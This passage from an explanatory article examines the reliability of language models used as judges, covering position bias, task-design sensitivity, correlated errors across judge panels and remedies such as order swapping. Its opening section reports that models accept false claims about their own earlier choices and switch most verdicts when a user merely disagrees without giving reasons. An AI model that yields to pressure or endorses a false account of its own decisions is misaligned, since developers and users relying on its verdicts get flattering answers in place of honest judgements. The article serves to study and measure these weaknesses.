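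### False statements and social pressure

Wu also tested whether model judges notice a false account of their own choice. Most people in the experiment with swapped answers did not report one. Fifteen models each compared up to 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

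The models had an easier task than the people, because the conversation still contained both answers and the models' own explanation. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a letter, A or B, and no explanation. Four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still caught it nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models compare the statement with their earlier explanation while others reread the answers. That may be right, but the letter was still in the conversation, so the models that accepted the false statement could have checked it. They may have taken the message as a correction from the user.

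Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another version, the message described the model's choice correctly, but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of switching was 91.4% across 13 models, excluding two affected by a coding error. The message always favoured the rejected answer and gave no reasons, so it provided no evidence about which answer was better. Some of the comparisons were close enough to justify switching, but surely not 90% of them.

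An ordinary judge never receives such a message. The danger is greater when a developer questions a surprising verdict in the same conversation and then records the second answer because it seems more considered. Asking again in a new conversation avoids this.

### Labels that change with the task design

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model counterpart to Kern and colleagues' experiment with five screen layouts. They had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model judged both labels together, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model completed every design three times.

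The models mostly reproduced their own labels when nothing changed between runs, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Repeating one design therefore shows that a model is reliable, but not that its labels would stay the same under another reasonable design. The labels also depended on the choice of model. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

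Results from people did not predict results from the models. Judging both labels together lowered the share of tweets called offensive by 6.0 percentage points for people, but raised it by 2.7 points for the models. Batching also affected the models differently, increasing hate speech labels in three and reducing them in four. A company that tests a labelling screen on its staff can't assume that the results apply to its LLM judge, or vice versa.

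Confidence scores did not solve the problem. They corresponded more closely to a model's agreement with itself than to its agreement with people, and asking for them raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs on the same items, or more than two if the exact percentage matters.

### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model judge the two answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts conflict. In Soumik's study, this raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

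The drop in a judge's score when the answers are also shown in swapped order is less alarming than it looks, because the lost points depended on which answer came first. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 22% of items when the answers are swapped. In a single order, it gets about half of those items right, which adds 11 points to its score. Swapping turns them into ties, which LLMBar counts as wrong, so the judge loses those points. A developer is better off knowing how much of the score depended on answer order.

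Zarei and colleagues tested two changes, letting judges call two summaries equal and having them write an analysis before choosing. Either change alone sometimes made verdicts less consistent. When judges compared summaries on four separate criteria, using both changes cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But asking about separate criteria had often increased that disagreement. Compared with simply asking which summary was better, the full procedure did better in seven of eight settings and worse in one. Judges using it called the summaries equal in both orders 51% to 67% of the time, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases.

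Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels of models from different companies still made correlated errors when given the same prompt.

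Language models used as judges can share a habit that people lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The human raters may also have considered whether the words were needed.

Another idea is to ask one model for several estimates and average them, which sometimes improves people's guesses. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 preregistered tests, some of which concerned other questions, 11 confirmed an effect, and the effects differed in direction. In one task, models read that something had happened and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking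 for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

The effect on anchoring was just as uneven. On a scale from 0 (an irrelevant number has no pull on the estimate) to 1 (the estimate moves fully with it), five estimates reduced the pull from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang used general questions of fact and probability, so the effect could differ for ratings of chatbot answers. A developer would have to test the method on the particular judge.

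### Biases that are easier to measure in a machine

The best argument for LLM judges is that such tests are easy to repeat. Reiter and colleagues ran every design three times, so they could separate the effect of a design from ordinary variation between runs, which Kern and colleagues could not do in their experiment with people. A model also retains nothing between separate calls, so researchers can repeat a question immediately without the first answer affecting the second.

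Some of these tests don't require knowing the correct answer. As Zarei and colleagues point out, swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which is better, so a judge that picks a different winner after the swap must be wrong at least once. A company could give a judge 500 pairs of booking replies in both orders and with three versions of the prompt. Those 3,000 calls would cost less than $2 at Soumik's price. Doing the same with people would require thousands of paid judgements, and the raters would start to recognise the replies.

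This advantage applies only to biases that show up when the presentation changes. A judge that always favours a confident tone will favour it in both orders and with every prompt. To find that bias, the company needs pairs with a known answer, such as a hesitant reply that gives the right table time and a confident one that gives the wrong time. Such pairs also separate good judges from bad ones. On JudgeBench, where labels are based on objective correctness, the kappas of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. This range was much wider than on MT-Bench.

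Providers also update their models, sometimes without notice, so a judge that passed in March may need testing again in June. Booking records also can't show which greeting callers would like better. The company can cheaply test whether the judge answers such a question consistently, but to check whether the answer is right, it has to ask callers which greeting they prefer.
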